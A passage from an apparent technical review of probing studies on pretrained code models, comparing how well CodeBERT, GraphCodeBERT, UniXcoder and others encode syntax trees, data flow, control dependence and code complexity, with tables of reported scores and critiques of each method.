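where *d<sub>T</sub>* is the number of steps between tokens *w<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>j</sub>* in the tree and |*c*| is the number of tokens in snippet *c*. A snippet has |*c*|² ordered pairs of tokens, so dividing by |*c*|² stops long snippets from dominating the fit.

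Wan and colleagues fitted the probe at each layer on snippets of up to 100 tokens. They scored it by Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the predicted distances with the ranking of the true ones and is 1 when the two agree completely. Only the order counts, so a probe that made every distance twice too large would still get a perfect score. These are the averages for Python:

| Vectors | Spearman correlation |
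|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token vectors, before any layer | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

The paper's text gives 84% for CodeBERT's layer 5 rather than 0.85, which would make GraphCodeBERT's lead 0.02 instead of 0.01. Either lead is small compared with the roughly 0.25 that CodeBERT's first five layers add to the plain token vectors.

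The 0.60 for the plain vectors is high, given that they contain nothing about the surrounding code. Part of it probably comes from the position entry in each starting vector, since tokens that are close in the text tend to be close in the tree. Wan and colleagues did not probe an untrained network, so their figures do not separate the effect of training from that of random mixing between tokens.

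GraphCodeBERT's lead is small, but it appears at every layer in Python, Java and PHP, so one badly fitted probe could not explain it. The layers are not independent tests, though, because they all belong to the same checkpoint and each computes its vectors from the layer below. Any difference between the two checkpoints, whatever its cause, could therefore affect every layer.

### What distances leave out

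The probe predicts the distance between tokens but not the labels of the nodes that join them. For example, it may place `x` and `b` two steps apart without indicating that the node joining them is an assignment. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Polar Probe, a later extension for natural language that also predicts the label and direction of each edge.

Exact distances between all pairs of leaves determine the shape of a tree, though not its labels or root. Biologists can use this to reconstruct evolutionary trees from differences between species. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore go too far in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* when they object that distances cannot recover the tree at all. Their objection has more force against the way Wan and colleagues scored their probe, because many wrong trees could still produce a correlation of 0.85 between two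 rankings.

Ma and colleagues also found a case where the distances between CodeBERT's vectors don't match those in the tree. In their small example function, the `a` and `b` of an if condition are two steps apart in the tree, while that `a` is four steps from another `a` in the return statement. Yet CodeBERT's vectors are 85.45 apart for the nearer pair and only 65.78 apart for the two `a`s. This is a good argument against measuring distances between raw vectors, but a weaker one against the probe, because *B* can shrink the directions that encode a token's name and keep the ones that encode its place in the tree.

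They also object that the number of steps between two tokens in the syntax tree may be a poor measure of how closely the tokens belong together, and this objection is harder to answer. In one of their examples, a parameter is as far from the next parameter as it is from the word `return` at the end of the function.

### Turning a tree into three lists

AST-Probe aims at the whole labelled tree. Its first stage involves no neural network and only rewrites the tree as three lists, ***d***, ***c*** and ***u***, which a probe can then predict. Take the block from the altered version of `f`, in which the return statement sits inside the if statement:

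```python
x = b
return x
```

The block's two children are an assignment with the leaves `x`, `=` and `b`, and a return statement with the leaves `return` and `x`. The method needs a binary tree, in which every inner node has exactly two children. The assignment has three, so the procedure inserts an empty node, written ∅, above `=` and `b`, which leaves the assignment with the children `x` and ∅.

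For each gap between neighbouring tokens, the procedure then finds the lowest node that contains both. It writes that node's height above the leaves in ***d*** and its label in ***c***:

| Gap | Height (***d***) | Label (***c***) |
|---|---|---|
| `x` and `=` | 2 | assignment |
| `=` and `b` | 1 | ∅ |
| `b` and `return` | 3 | block |
| `return` and `x` | 1 | return statement |

The third list, ***u***, has one entry per token, and every entry is empty for this fragment. If the last line were a bare `return`, the return statement would have only one child, so the procedure would delete the node and record its label in that token's entry in ***u***. When an inner node's only child is also an inner node, the procedure merges the two and gives them a joint label.

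Recovering the tree starts with the largest number in ***d***, which is 3. It splits the fragment between `b` and `return`, and the matching entry in ***c*** labels the top node "block". On the left, the larger number is 2, so the next split separates `x` from `= b` under an assignment. The 1 then separates `=` from `b` under the empty node. On the right, the only number separates `return` from `x` under a return statement. Deleting the empty node and attaching its children to the assignment restores the original tree.

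The tree depends only on which split is highest within each stretch of code, so the heights (20, 5, 90, 7) would give the same tree as (2, 1, 3, 1). The probe therefore has to rank the splits correctly, which is easier than predicting their exact heights.

### Predicting the lists from a model's vectors

Hernández López and colleagues assume that syntax occupies a subspace of the model's vectors, meaning a limited set of directions within the 768 dimensions. A matrix *P* with 128 rows projects each token's vector onto this subspace, giving a shorter vector *s<sub>i</sub>* = *Ph<sub>i</sub>*. The predicted height for the gap between tokens *i* − 1 and *i* is the squared distance between their projections:

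*d̂<sub>i</sub>* = ‖*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> − *s<sub>i</sub>*‖².

The loss for the heights compares every pair of gaps:

*L<sub>d</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> max(0, 1 − sign(*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>j</sub>*)(*d̂<sub>i</sub>* − *d̂<sub>j</sub>*)).

In the fragment, the true height is 3 between `b` and `return` and 2 between `x` and `=`. This pair of heights adds nothing to the loss once the first predicted height exceeds the second by at least 1.

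For the labels in ***c***, the probe learns one vector *v* for each possible label. It scores a label by the dot product (*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> − *s<sub>i</sub>*)·*v* and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. It predicts ***u*** in the same way from *s<sub>i</sub>* alone. The full loss is

*L* = *L<sub>d</sub>* + *L<sub>c</sub>* + *L<sub>u</sub>* + 5‖*PP*<sup>T</sup> − *I*‖².

The last term pushes the rows of *P* to have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. The projection can then keep some directions and drop others but cannot stretch them, whereas the matrix in Wan's distance probe can do both. Even so, *P* has 98,304 weights, roughly twenty times as many as Troshin and Chirkova's linear data-flow probe, so the baseline from an untrained network is important.

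*DeepCodeProbe* (2024) argues that predicting the lists from a model's vectors indicates that the model can represent the language's syntax, because trees can be converted to lists and back. That argument needs the baseline too, because a probe on random layers also recovers part of the tree.

### How many dimensions syntax takes up

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the subspace, from 8 dimensions to 512 in powers of two. For every model and language, the best size was between 64 and 128 dimensions, or 8% to 17% of the full vector. Smaller subspaces presumably have too few dimensions to encode a tree.

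The decline at larger sizes comes partly from the design of the probe. A projection that keeps nearly all 768 directions without stretching any of them is effectively a rotation, which preserves the distances between vectors. The predicted heights then depend on everything the vectors encode, including token names. The range of 64 to 128 dimensions is therefore the best compromise for this probe, not a direct measurement of how many dimensions syntax occupies. The results do show that using 128 dimensions for the main comparison did not favour either model, and they give no sign that GraphCodeBERT stores syntax more compactly than CodeBERT.

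### A very small lead for GraphCodeBERT

Hernández López and colleagues used 20,000 functions to train the probe, 2,000 to validate it and 4,000 to test it for each of Python, JavaScript and Go. They trained a separate probe for every layer of every model. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token all match those of a node in the true tree. In the fragment above, a probe that got the block and the return statement right but labelled the assignment as a comparison would score two out of three.

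The table gives the F1 at each model's best layer. CodeBERTa is a smaller code model with six layers. Neither CodeT5 nor CodeBERT is given a tree or graph.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.3710 | 0.3642 | 0.4692 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.6679 | 0.6459 | 0.7846 |
| RoBERTa (trained on prose) | 0.6841 | 0.6580 | 0.7653 |
| CodeT5 | 0.7016 | 0.6706 | 0.7792 |
| CodeBERT | 0.7513 | 0.7186 | 0.8134 |
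| GraphCodeBERT | 0.7545 | 0.7196 | 0.8218 |

GraphCodeBERT scores highest in all three languages, leading by 0.0032 in Python, 0.0010 in JavaScript and 0.0084 in Go. In Python, training on text raised CodeBERT's score 0.3803 above the untrained network's, and GraphCodeBERT's lead is 0.8% of that gain. The lead is 0.3% of the gain in JavaScript and 2.4% in Go.

In Python, RoBERTa covers 82% of the distance from the untrained network to CodeBERT, even though it was trained on English prose. CodeBERT's training on code and comments added a further 0.067, about 21 times GraphCodeBERT's lead.

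In Python and JavaScript, the probe recovers slightly less of the tree from GraphCodeBERT than from CodeBERT. Recall, the share of true nodes that the probe finds, is 0.7647 for GraphCodeBERT and 0.7657 for CodeBERT in Python, and 0.7277 and 0.7297 in JavaScript. GraphCodeBERT still has the higher F1 in both languages because its precision is higher, meaning a smaller share of the nodes predicted from its vectors are wrong. It is ahead on both recall and precision only in Go.

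### Why the two groups disagreed

Wan and colleagues concluded from their correlations that explicitly building syntax structure into pretraining helps. Hernández López and colleagues saw a similarly small lead and declined to say which model was best, though they remarked later in the paper that GraphCodeBERT's slight advantage coincides with better results on practical tasks such as code search.

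The more cautious reading is better, both because the numbers are close and because GraphCodeBERT never received syntax structure. Wan and colleagues describe it as a model that preserves syntax, but its extra training was on data flow, and both probes test the syntax tree. The two structures overlap a little. In `f`, two of the eight data-flow edges, those into `x` on lines 2 and 4, join tokens with the same parent in the tree. The other six connect different parts of the function. Training on data flow might therefore teach a model some syntax, which would fit a very small lead. Such a lead would fit equally well with GraphCodeBERT having started from CodeBERT's weights and then trained further on code.

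For the same reason, the small lead is not evidence against structure-aware pretraining in general. Neither group tested UniXcoder, which was trained on flattened syntax trees and is the natural candidate for these probes.

### Later tests with UniXcoder

Anand, Verma and colleagues did include UniXcoder in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They took pairs of tokens from Python functions, with a keyword such as `if` or `def` as the first token, and labelled each pair by the distance between the tokens in the syntax tree (2 to 6 steps) and by whether they share a parent. They then clustered the pairs' vectors with DirectProbe and checked whether new pairs landed in the right cluster.

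The distance test can be demanding. In `f`, the `if` on line 3 is three steps from the `b` that follows it, because a comparison node lies between them. If the line were `if b:`, the two tokens would be two steps apart. The probe can distinguish these cases only if the vectors reflect the form of the condition.

Averaging the published accuracies over the labels gives these percentages:

| Test | Layer | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
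|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, keyword to any token | 5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| | 12 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 47.8 |
| Distance, keyword to identifier | 5 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| | 12 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Same parent, keyword and any token | 5 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| | 12 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 62.5 |
| Same parent, keyword and identifier | 5 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 84.0 |
| | 12 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 51.5 |

Guessing would score 20% on distance and 50% on shared parents. CodeBERT, the text-only model, is ahead of GraphCodeBERT in six of the eight rows, level in one and behind in one. Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. The shared-parent tests used only 600 held-out pairs, which gives an accuracy near 90% a standard error of about 1.2 points. But the results show no sign of the lead that Wan and colleagues found.

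UniXcoder comes last in every row. It trails CodeBERT by 0.6 to 6.4 points at layer 5 and by much more at layer 12, where it is close to chance at telling whether a keyword and an identifier share a parent. The last layer is probably a poor place to judge UniXcoder, because two of its training tasks use either the average of its final vectors over the whole function or next-token prediction, and neither requires a token's final vector to preserve the token's place in the tree. The middle layers are a fairer test, and UniXcoder shows no visible advantage from training on trees there.

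Anand and colleagues also use their clusters to criticise linear probes. If a model encoded tree distance linearly, they argue, DirectProbe would need only one cluster for each label. In the last layer of GraphCodeBERT, it needed nine clusters for five distances. This is a fair warning about linear classifiers, but a weaker objection to the distance probe. Even if the vectors matched the tree perfectly, with a separate direction for every edge, pairs two steps apart would differ in many directions, depending on which two edges lay between them. A single cluster could not contain them all without including pairs at other distances.

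### Other ways of testing syntax

Ma and colleagues tested for syntax without using distances. In one test, a classifier predicts whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree. In another, it predicts the role of a single token, such as whether a bracket belongs to a condition or to a list of arguments. They ran each experiment three times, on Java and on C/C++ programs. Their classifier was a small nonlinear network, so their scores are weaker evidence about how directly the vectors encode syntax.

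On the subtree test, GraphCodeBERT was slightly ahead in Java. In C/C++, CodeT5 did best from layers 4 to 8 and GraphCodeBERT did best at layer 12. CodeT5 may have benefited from pretraining data that included C, which CodeBERT's and GraphCodeBERT's did not. On token roles, CodeBERT was marginally better than GraphCodeBERT in the middle layers, and GraphCodeBERT was best at the last layer. UniXcoder did worse than the others, particularly after layer 7.

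Ma and colleagues suggest two explanations for UniXcoder's weakness. Its left-to-right and denoising tasks may interfere with what it learns from masked language modelling, and its encoder and decoder share weights. Both are reasonable guesses, and neither involves the syntax trees, which could have helped UniXcoder while its other training tasks did more harm. If either study used the "unimodal" checkpoint, the UniXcoder it tested may not have been trained on syntax trees at all.

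Syntax does not seem to be easier to recover from larger models. Ma and colleagues also tested StarCoder and CodeLlama, two much larger code models from 2023, and found no clear advantage over the four older ones. On the subtree test, the larger models did best around layers 4 and 5, out of 32 layers in CodeLlama and 40 in StarCoder.

The best layer also depends on the test. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT peak at layer 4 or 5 in AST-Probe, but all four older models peak between layers 2 and 4 on the subtree test and much later on token roles. In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) locate syntax in the intermediate layers. They use a linear classifier that decides whether a tree stripped of its token text belongs to a given piece of code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that in two code models, accuracy at predicting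 tree nodes is high in the early layers, drops in the middle and recovers towards the end. A comparison at one fixed layer can therefore favour whichever model peaks there, which could easily produce a lead of 0.01.

*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses AST-Probe's three lists to locate faults in AI-generated code. It fine-tunes CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 to detect code that does not do what its user asked for, then rebuilds the syntax tree from the model's vectors and compares it with the real one to find the faulty line. The best version ranked a faulty line first in 43% of cases and among the top five in 74%. These scores measure fault-finding after fine-tuning, so they do not rank the pretrained models by how much syntax they encode.

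The 2026 result most relevant to these comparisons comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared two models matched in size and amount of training data. CodeSSM is a state space model, which passes information along the sequence without attention, while RoCoder uses attention, as CodeBERT does. After pretraining, CodeSSM's vectors gave the better syntax scores, so architecture can affect how much syntax a probe recovers. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder are less closely matched, because their training data, training tasks and number of training steps all differ.

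## Do structure-trained models encode data flow and control dependence better?

GraphCodeBERT never received syntax trees, but one of its pretraining tasks was to recover hidden data-flow edges. If adding structure to pretraining changes what a probe can recover, the change should therefore be easiest to see in tests of data flow. None of the pretraining tasks involved control dependence, so testing it gives some idea of how far any gain extends.

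### Data-flow edges in Java

Troshin and Chirkova's linear probe takes the vectors of two tokens and assigns the pair one of three labels. "Comes from" links an occurrence of a variable to an earlier occurrence that supplies its value, as with the returned `x` and the `x` on line 4 of the running example `f`. "Computed from" links an assigned variable to a variable on the right of the equals sign, as with the `x` and `b` on line 4. The third label means that the pair has no edge. Of the eight edges in `f`, six are "comes from" and two are "computed from".

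The pairs with no edge are random pairs of suitable tokens, and there are roughly as many of them as pairs with an edge. Besides CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, Troshin and Chirkova tested BERT, which was trained on English prose; CodeGPT2, which reads code from left to right; and PLBART, which was trained to restore corrupted code and prose. For each model, they used one quarter of the data to choose the best layer and averaged that layer's error over the other three quarters.

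All six models beat the most-frequent-label baseline, and GraphCodeBERT had the lowest error. Troshin and Chirkova credit its edge-prediction training. They show its error only in charts, but they print the errors of PLBART and CodeT5 for two sizes of each model. Neither model received a tree or a graph. These are the error rates in percent, including three other probes:

| Probe | PLBART, 140M | PLBART, 400M | CodeT5, 60M | CodeT5, 220M |
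|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow edge | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Undeclared variable | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Misused variable | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Position in the syntax tree | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The four errors on data-flow edges are almost identical. Neither a larger network nor CodeT5's training on identifiers made much difference, so an advantage from training aimed directly at edges could have shown up clearly on this probe.

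### What the linear probe cannot detect

It is less clear that the probe measures whether two particular tokens are connected. Consider how strongly it prefers "computed from" to "no edge" for a pair. Since the probe is linear, this preference is a sum of one number *s* that depends only on the first token, another number *t* that depends only on the second, and a constant. In `f`, *x*<sub>2</sub> is computed from *a*<sub>2</sub>, and *x*<sub>4</sub> from *b*<sub>4</sub>. Swapping the partners gives two pairs with no edge. But whatever the vectors are,

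[*s*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + *t*(*a*<sub>2</sub>)] + [*s*(*x*<sub>4</sub>) + *t*(*b*<sub>4</sub>)] = [*s*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + *t*(*b*<sub>4</sub>)] + [*s*(*x*<sub>4</sub>) + *t*(*a*<sub>2</sub>)].

The two real edges have the same total score as the two false ones. The probe therefore cannot get all four pairs right.

Random pairs seldom pose this problem, so a linear probe can still do well by recognising each token's role, such as learning that a variable just left of an equals sign is usually computed from something. GraphCodeBERT may lead partly because its vectors encode these roles more clearly.

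Troshin and Chirkova also tried a three-layer nonlinear probe, and their main results held. This probe did significantly better than the linear one on data-flow edges and about the same on the other tasks, as one would expect if the vectors contain information about connections that a linear probe misses. But part of the improvement may come from the nonlinear probe's ability to compare the names of two tokens by itself.

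### The same test in Python

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* uses the same three labels with Python functions and harder negative examples. Anand and colleagues first picked a variable, then drew both the pairs with an edge and the pairs without one from those that included it. They clustered the joined vectors with DirectProbe, as in their syntax tests. The accuracies are in percent, and the last column averages the three labels:

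| Layer | Model | No edge | Comes from | Computed from | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | CodeBERT | 70 | 95 | 94 | 86.3 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 68 | 94 | 94 | 85.3 |
| | UniXcoder | 66 | 93 | 91 | 83.3 |
| 9 | CodeBERT | 70 | 95 | 94 | 86.3 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 73 | 95 | 95 | 87.7 |
| | UniXcoder | 64 | 90 | 88 | 80.7 |
| 12 | CodeBERT | 69 | 91 | 90 | 83.3 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 71 | 94 | 93 | 86.0 |
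| | UniXcoder | 54 | 72 | 79 | 68.3 |

With 900 held-out pairs, each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT therefore score about the same at layers 5 and 9. GraphCodeBERT's 2.7-point lead at layer 12 is harder to attribute to chance, and it appears on all three labels.

GraphCodeBERT's lead in the last layers is consistent with its training. Its edge-prediction loss applied to the final vectors, so training favored keeping data-flow information through to the last layer. CodeBERT was trained without this loss, and its average drops by 3.0 points between layers 9 and 12, compared with 1.7 for GraphCodeBERT. This suggests that training on data flow did more to preserve the information in the last layers than to increase it in the middle ones.

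Every model is weakest in the "no edge" column. Even with GraphCodeBERT's vectors at their best, the classifier predicts an edge for more than a quarter of the pairs that have none. Some of these errors probably come from pairs that share a name but have no edge between them, such as the `x`s on lines 2 and 4 of `f`. GraphCodeBERT's training included few such pairs, because a randomly drawn pair without an edge usually has two different names.

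Anand and colleagues count clusters again and conclude that models encode data flow nonlinearly too. The evidence for CodeBERT is weak. Its last layer needed four clusters for three labels, but one cluster contains only a single pair. GraphCodeBERT's last layer needed seven, two of which contain one pair each. GraphCodeBERT's final vectors are more accurate than CodeBERT's on this test, but they do not arrange data flow more simply.

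UniXcoder does worse than the other two at every layer. Its flattened trees don't mark where values come from, so there was little reason to expect a gain on this test. As in the syntax tests, it is unclear which checkpoint the study used and whether the last layer is a fair one to test. The mode may also matter. Troshin and Chirkova found an error on data-flow edges of 16.1% with vectors from CodeT5's encoder and 23.0% with vectors from its decoder, so UniXcoder could be at a similar disadvantage if it ran in decoder mode.

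### What a win on a trained task shows

GraphCodeBERT has an advantage on the probe by Anand and colleagues because its training used data-flow edges extracted by the same method, that of Guo and colleagues. The probe's functions also come from the held-out part of CodeSearchNet, the collection used to train GraphCodeBERT. A model can therefore score higher on the probe by learning that method's conventions, such as counting both assignments in `f` as sources of the returned `x`.

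However, GraphCodeBERT learned to predict edges between its data-flow nodes, while the probe uses the vectors of ordinary code tokens, apparently with no graph in the input. A lead on the probe is therefore evidence that the skill carried over from nodes to tokens, but only weak evidence that the model learned anything else about structure.

Text-only pretraining also trains specific skills, such as inferring types from context. In *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?*, an early version of *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier could infer a variable's type from its context. In `a = b + c`, for example, the type of `a` depends on the types of `b` and `c`. Masked language modelling often poses the same problem, because the hidden token may be a type name such as `int`.

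On Java programs, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time with vectors from CodeBERT's layer 11, and at most 50.2% with vectors from an untrained network. On C/C++ programs, the figures were 81.5% and 44.3%. So a training task can greatly raise a probe's score when the task and the probe overlap closely. GraphCodeBERT's edge training was associated with a gain of at most 2.7 points over CodeBERT at the layers in the table. The comparison is a little unfair to GraphCodeBERT because CodeBERT had already learned a good deal about data flow from text, but "no edge" accuracy was near 70%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

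Ma and colleagues also report a result outside probing that hints that models retain useful information from data-flow training. They added examples built from data-dependence paths to the training set of a defect-detection task. CodeBERT's F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.540, whereas repeating the original examples to reach the same number lowered it to 0.503. GraphCodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.589 to 0.569. One explanation is that GraphCodeBERT already had most of the information the new examples provided. But CodeT5, which had no graph in pretraining, also gained little. Its F1 rose from 0.588 to 0.602, and its accuracy fell slightly. The two models' higher starting scores may therefore explain the pattern just as well.

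### Undeclared and misused variables

A more informative test would use a property that GraphCodeBERT never had to predict. Two of Troshin and Chirkova's probes come closer to this.

The first tests for scope. The researchers take a variable declaration in a Java method and insert, at a random later point, a statement that prints the variable. If the declaration is inside an if block and the new statement comes after the block, the variable is undeclared there. The probe has to detect this using only the vector for the variable's name in the new statement.

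The second tests for misuse. The researchers replace one occurrence of a variable with another name from the same snippet, as if the last line of `f` were `return a`. The probe must predict whether the name at that position is the right one. The code usually remains grammatical, so the syntax tree gives little help.

GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 did best on both probes. Troshin and Chirkova suggest this is because both models' training included tasks about variables. The scope probe is close to GraphCodeBERT's data-flow training, since an undeclared variable has no earlier occurrence in scope to supply its value. The misuse probe is less similar to that training, although a wrong variable name also changes the data-flow graph.

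A graph is one way to improve scores on both probes, but it does not seem to be necessary, since CodeT5 does well without one. Size also helps. The larger PLBART, which has no code-specific training task, closes about four fifths of the gap between the smaller PLBART and the larger CodeT5 on each probe. The remaining gap need not come from CodeT5's tasks, because the two families also learned from very different collections of code.

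Troshin and Chirkova's fourth local probe leaves almost no room for a gain, because the error rates for PLBART and CodeT5 are all below 1.5%. The task is to predict a token's path from the root of the syntax tree, limited to the 15 most common paths. A path of [1, 2, 1] means the root's first child, then that node's second child, then that node's first child. The baseline predicts each token's most common path. When Troshin and Chirkova masked punctuation, PLBART's results got worse on almost every probe, so some of this success depends on brackets and semicolons.

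### Control dependence and other relations between statements

Control dependence is the clearest test of whether GraphCodeBERT's training on data flow carried over to other kinds of structure, because a model could learn every edge in the data-flow graph without learning which statements determine whether others run.

Ma and colleagues tested it alongside data dependence and control flow. They used the program-analysis tool Joern to build a graph of each kind for a large number of Java and C/C++ programs. Each node is a whole statement, unlike the single tokens in Troshin and Chirkova's probe. In `f`, the pairs would include:

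| Relation | Linked statements in `f` |
|---|---|
| Control dependence | 3 → 4 |
| Data dependence | 2 → 5, 4 → 5 |
| Control flow | 2 → 3, 3 → 4, 3 → 5, 4 → 5 |

For each pair of statements, the probe uses its own small attention unit to condense each statement's token vectors into one vector. A nonlinear classifier then predicts whether the graph has an edge between the two statements.

They also ran a broader test, which they call semantic propagation, of whether a second statement belongs to the same dependence graph as the first. In the control-dependence graph of `f`, lines 3 and 4 would belong together, but line 5 would not belong with them.

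On the edge test, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT performed equally well for all three relations. Ma and colleagues write that GraphCodeBERT's data-flow input did not make its representations encode more about program behaviour, and that researchers underestimate how much models learn from masked language modelling. In their abstract, however, they describe GraphCodeBERT as superior on control flow and data dependence and similar on control dependence. In both accounts, the data-flow input did not improve results on control dependence in this test.

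The broader test did favour GraphCodeBERT at almost every layer. But Ma and colleagues also measured how much each model improved over an untrained version of itself. In Java, CodeBERT improved more than GraphCodeBERT on control dependence, and after layer 6 it also improved more on data dependence. If GraphCodeBERT still scored higher after improving less, its untrained version must have led by more than the trained one did. The two models have the same architecture, so their untrained versions differ only in their random weights, unless Ma and colleagues included the data-flow graph in GraphCodeBERT's input, which their wording leaves unclear. A final lead smaller than the gap between the untrained versions is poor evidence that data-flow training had an effect.

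The probes may also be too permissive to separate two trained models. In a version of the study that covers CodeBERT alone, Ma and colleagues give figures for one of the data-dependence tests. The table compares the best layer of CodeBERT with the best layer of an untrained network:

| Accuracy, data dependence | Java | C/C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, best layer | 81.7% | 78.6% |
| CodeBERT, best layer | 84.2% | 81.2% |

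All of CodeBERT's pretraining adds only about 2.6 points. The nonlinear classifier can probably get most of its score by detecting that two statements contain the same variable name, and random token vectors are enough for that as long as they are consistent. Since this test barely detects the effect of pretraining, it is unlikely to detect the smaller effect of adding data flow.

Attention gives a similar picture. For each of the 144 attention heads in each model, Ma and colleagues tested whether the head gives more weight to tokens in related statements than to other tokens. The table shows how many heads passed:

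| Relation | CodeBERT, Java | GraphCodeBERT, Java | CodeBERT, C/C++ | GraphCodeBERT, C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependence | 133 | 135 | 115 | 124 |
| Control flow | 129 | 136 | 141 | 139 |
| Control dependence | 65 | 71 | 93 | 86 |

GraphCodeBERT has more such heads for data dependence in both datasets. For control dependence, it has more in Java but fewer in C/C++. With more than 10,000 inputs, even a tiny difference in attention can pass the test, so the counts show how many heads have a preference, not how strong it is. Ma and colleagues concluded that both models are weak on control dependence and proposed adding it to pretraining. PDBERT, the model in *Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks* (2024), was later pretrained to predict control and data dependence together.

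### Larger and newer models

The 2024 version of Ma and colleagues' study added UniXcoder, CodeT5 and three larger models (StarCoder, CodeLlama and CodeT5+). UniXcoder, which also trailed on the syntax tests, was the weakest of the older models overall.

Ma and colleagues found that all seven models encode syntax well and program behaviour to some extent, with different models ahead on different tests. The information seemed harder to extract from the larger models. They caution that a low score shows only that their probe has more trouble finding the information, not that the information is missing. In Anand and colleagues' data-flow test, CodeGen, with 3.7 billion parameters, averaged 80.3% at its last layer, below both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Because CodeGen can write programs, which the two older models were not built to do, this result is a reason not to treat the probe's score as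 a measure of overall ability.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) later applied similar probes to general-purpose language models. It turns Python solutions into dependency graphs and trains linear probes on the frozen models' vectors. A statement depends on the most recent statements that produced the variables it reads and on any if statement or loop around it. If it has no such dependency, it depends on earlier statements instead. The graphs therefore combine data flow, control dependence and, in places, statement order. For line 4 of `f`, the links to the parameter `b` and to the if statement would count as the same kind of dependency. A high score on such a graph could come mostly from data flow, so a test of control dependence would need to score the control-dependence edges separately.

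## What do probes of whole functions show?

A probe can also test whether a single vector for a whole function encodes a property of that function, such as its number of branches. This differs from probing tokens or statements, because the token vectors may together encode every branch without any one of them encoding the number of branches. Karmakar and Robbes used mainly whole-function probes in two studies, a small one in 2021 and a much larger one, *INSPECT*, in 2023. GraphCodeBERT did better than CodeBERT on the first study's only structural task, but did worse on the same property in the second.

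### Four tasks in 2021

In the first study, Karmakar and Robbes collected Java methods from large open projects and built a balanced set of 10,000 examples for each of four tasks. They fitted linear classifiers to vectors from three code models and from BERT, which was trained on English prose.

One task is the single-token test described earlier, in which the probe names a type of syntax-tree node. The others concern a whole piece of code. The probe has to place its length in one of five ranges, predict its cyclomatic complexity (a measure of branching) on a scale from 0 to 9, or detect a misspelled type name, such as `itn` for `int`. These are the accuracies in percent:

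| Model | Length | Tree node | Complexity | Misspelled type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

Karmakar and Robbes judged GraphCodeBERT the most consistent model overall, although it ranked last on tree nodes. They attributed its 5.3-point lead over CodeBERT on complexity to its training, which was the most structured.

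BERT's scores make that explanation less convincing. BERT, which had no pretraining aimed at code, beat CodeBERT on three of the four tasks, including complexity. Karmakar and Robbes doubted that BERT knew much about code and thought it more likely that the code models had learned less than expected.

The complexity scores may partly reflect method length. Longer methods tend to have more branches, so a probe can predict complexity fairly well from a vector that encodes length. BERT and GraphCodeBERT had the two best scores for both length and complexity. A baseline that predicted complexity from length alone would have tested this explanation, but the study compares the complexity scores only with guessing.

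GraphCodeBERT's other win, on misspelled types, has little to do with structure. With only 100 training examples, its vectors gave better results than BERT's did with 10,000. Misspelling `int` doesn't move any branch of the syntax tree or add any edge to the data-flow graph. Exposure to normally written code would be enough to detect the error, and GraphCodeBERT's further training gave it more of that exposure than CodeBERT had.

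### What it takes to predict complexity

For a single function, cyclomatic complexity follows from the control-flow graph:

*M* = *E* − *N* + 2,

where *E* is the number of edges and *N* the number of nodes. The body of the running example `f` has four statements and four control-flow edges, so *M* = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. (Under this formula a function can't score 0. The tool that Karmakar and Robbes used in 2021 presumably counts only the decisions, which would give `f` a 1.)

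In ordinary code, *M* is the number of two-way decisions plus one, so calculating it doesn't require a graph. Counting words such as `if` and `while`, along with a few operators, gives nearly the same answer. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes in work on detecting vulnerabilities with compressed language models, therefore overstates the case in describing complexity as something a model can predict only by deeply understanding the code. The other property it probes, Halstead difficulty, is also calculated from counts of operators and operands.

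Path complexity, one of the tasks added in *INSPECT*, depends more on how the decisions are arranged. It concerns the number of different routes through a function. Compare two if statements in sequence with the same two nested:

```python
if a > 0:
    x = a
if b > 0:
    x = b
```

```python
if a > 0:
    x = a
    if b > 0:
        x = b
```

Both fragments have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. The first has four routes, because each condition can be true or false regardless of the other. The second has three, because the inner condition is never checked if the outer one fails. Ten if statements in sequence would have a cyclomatic complexity of 11 and 1,024 routes.

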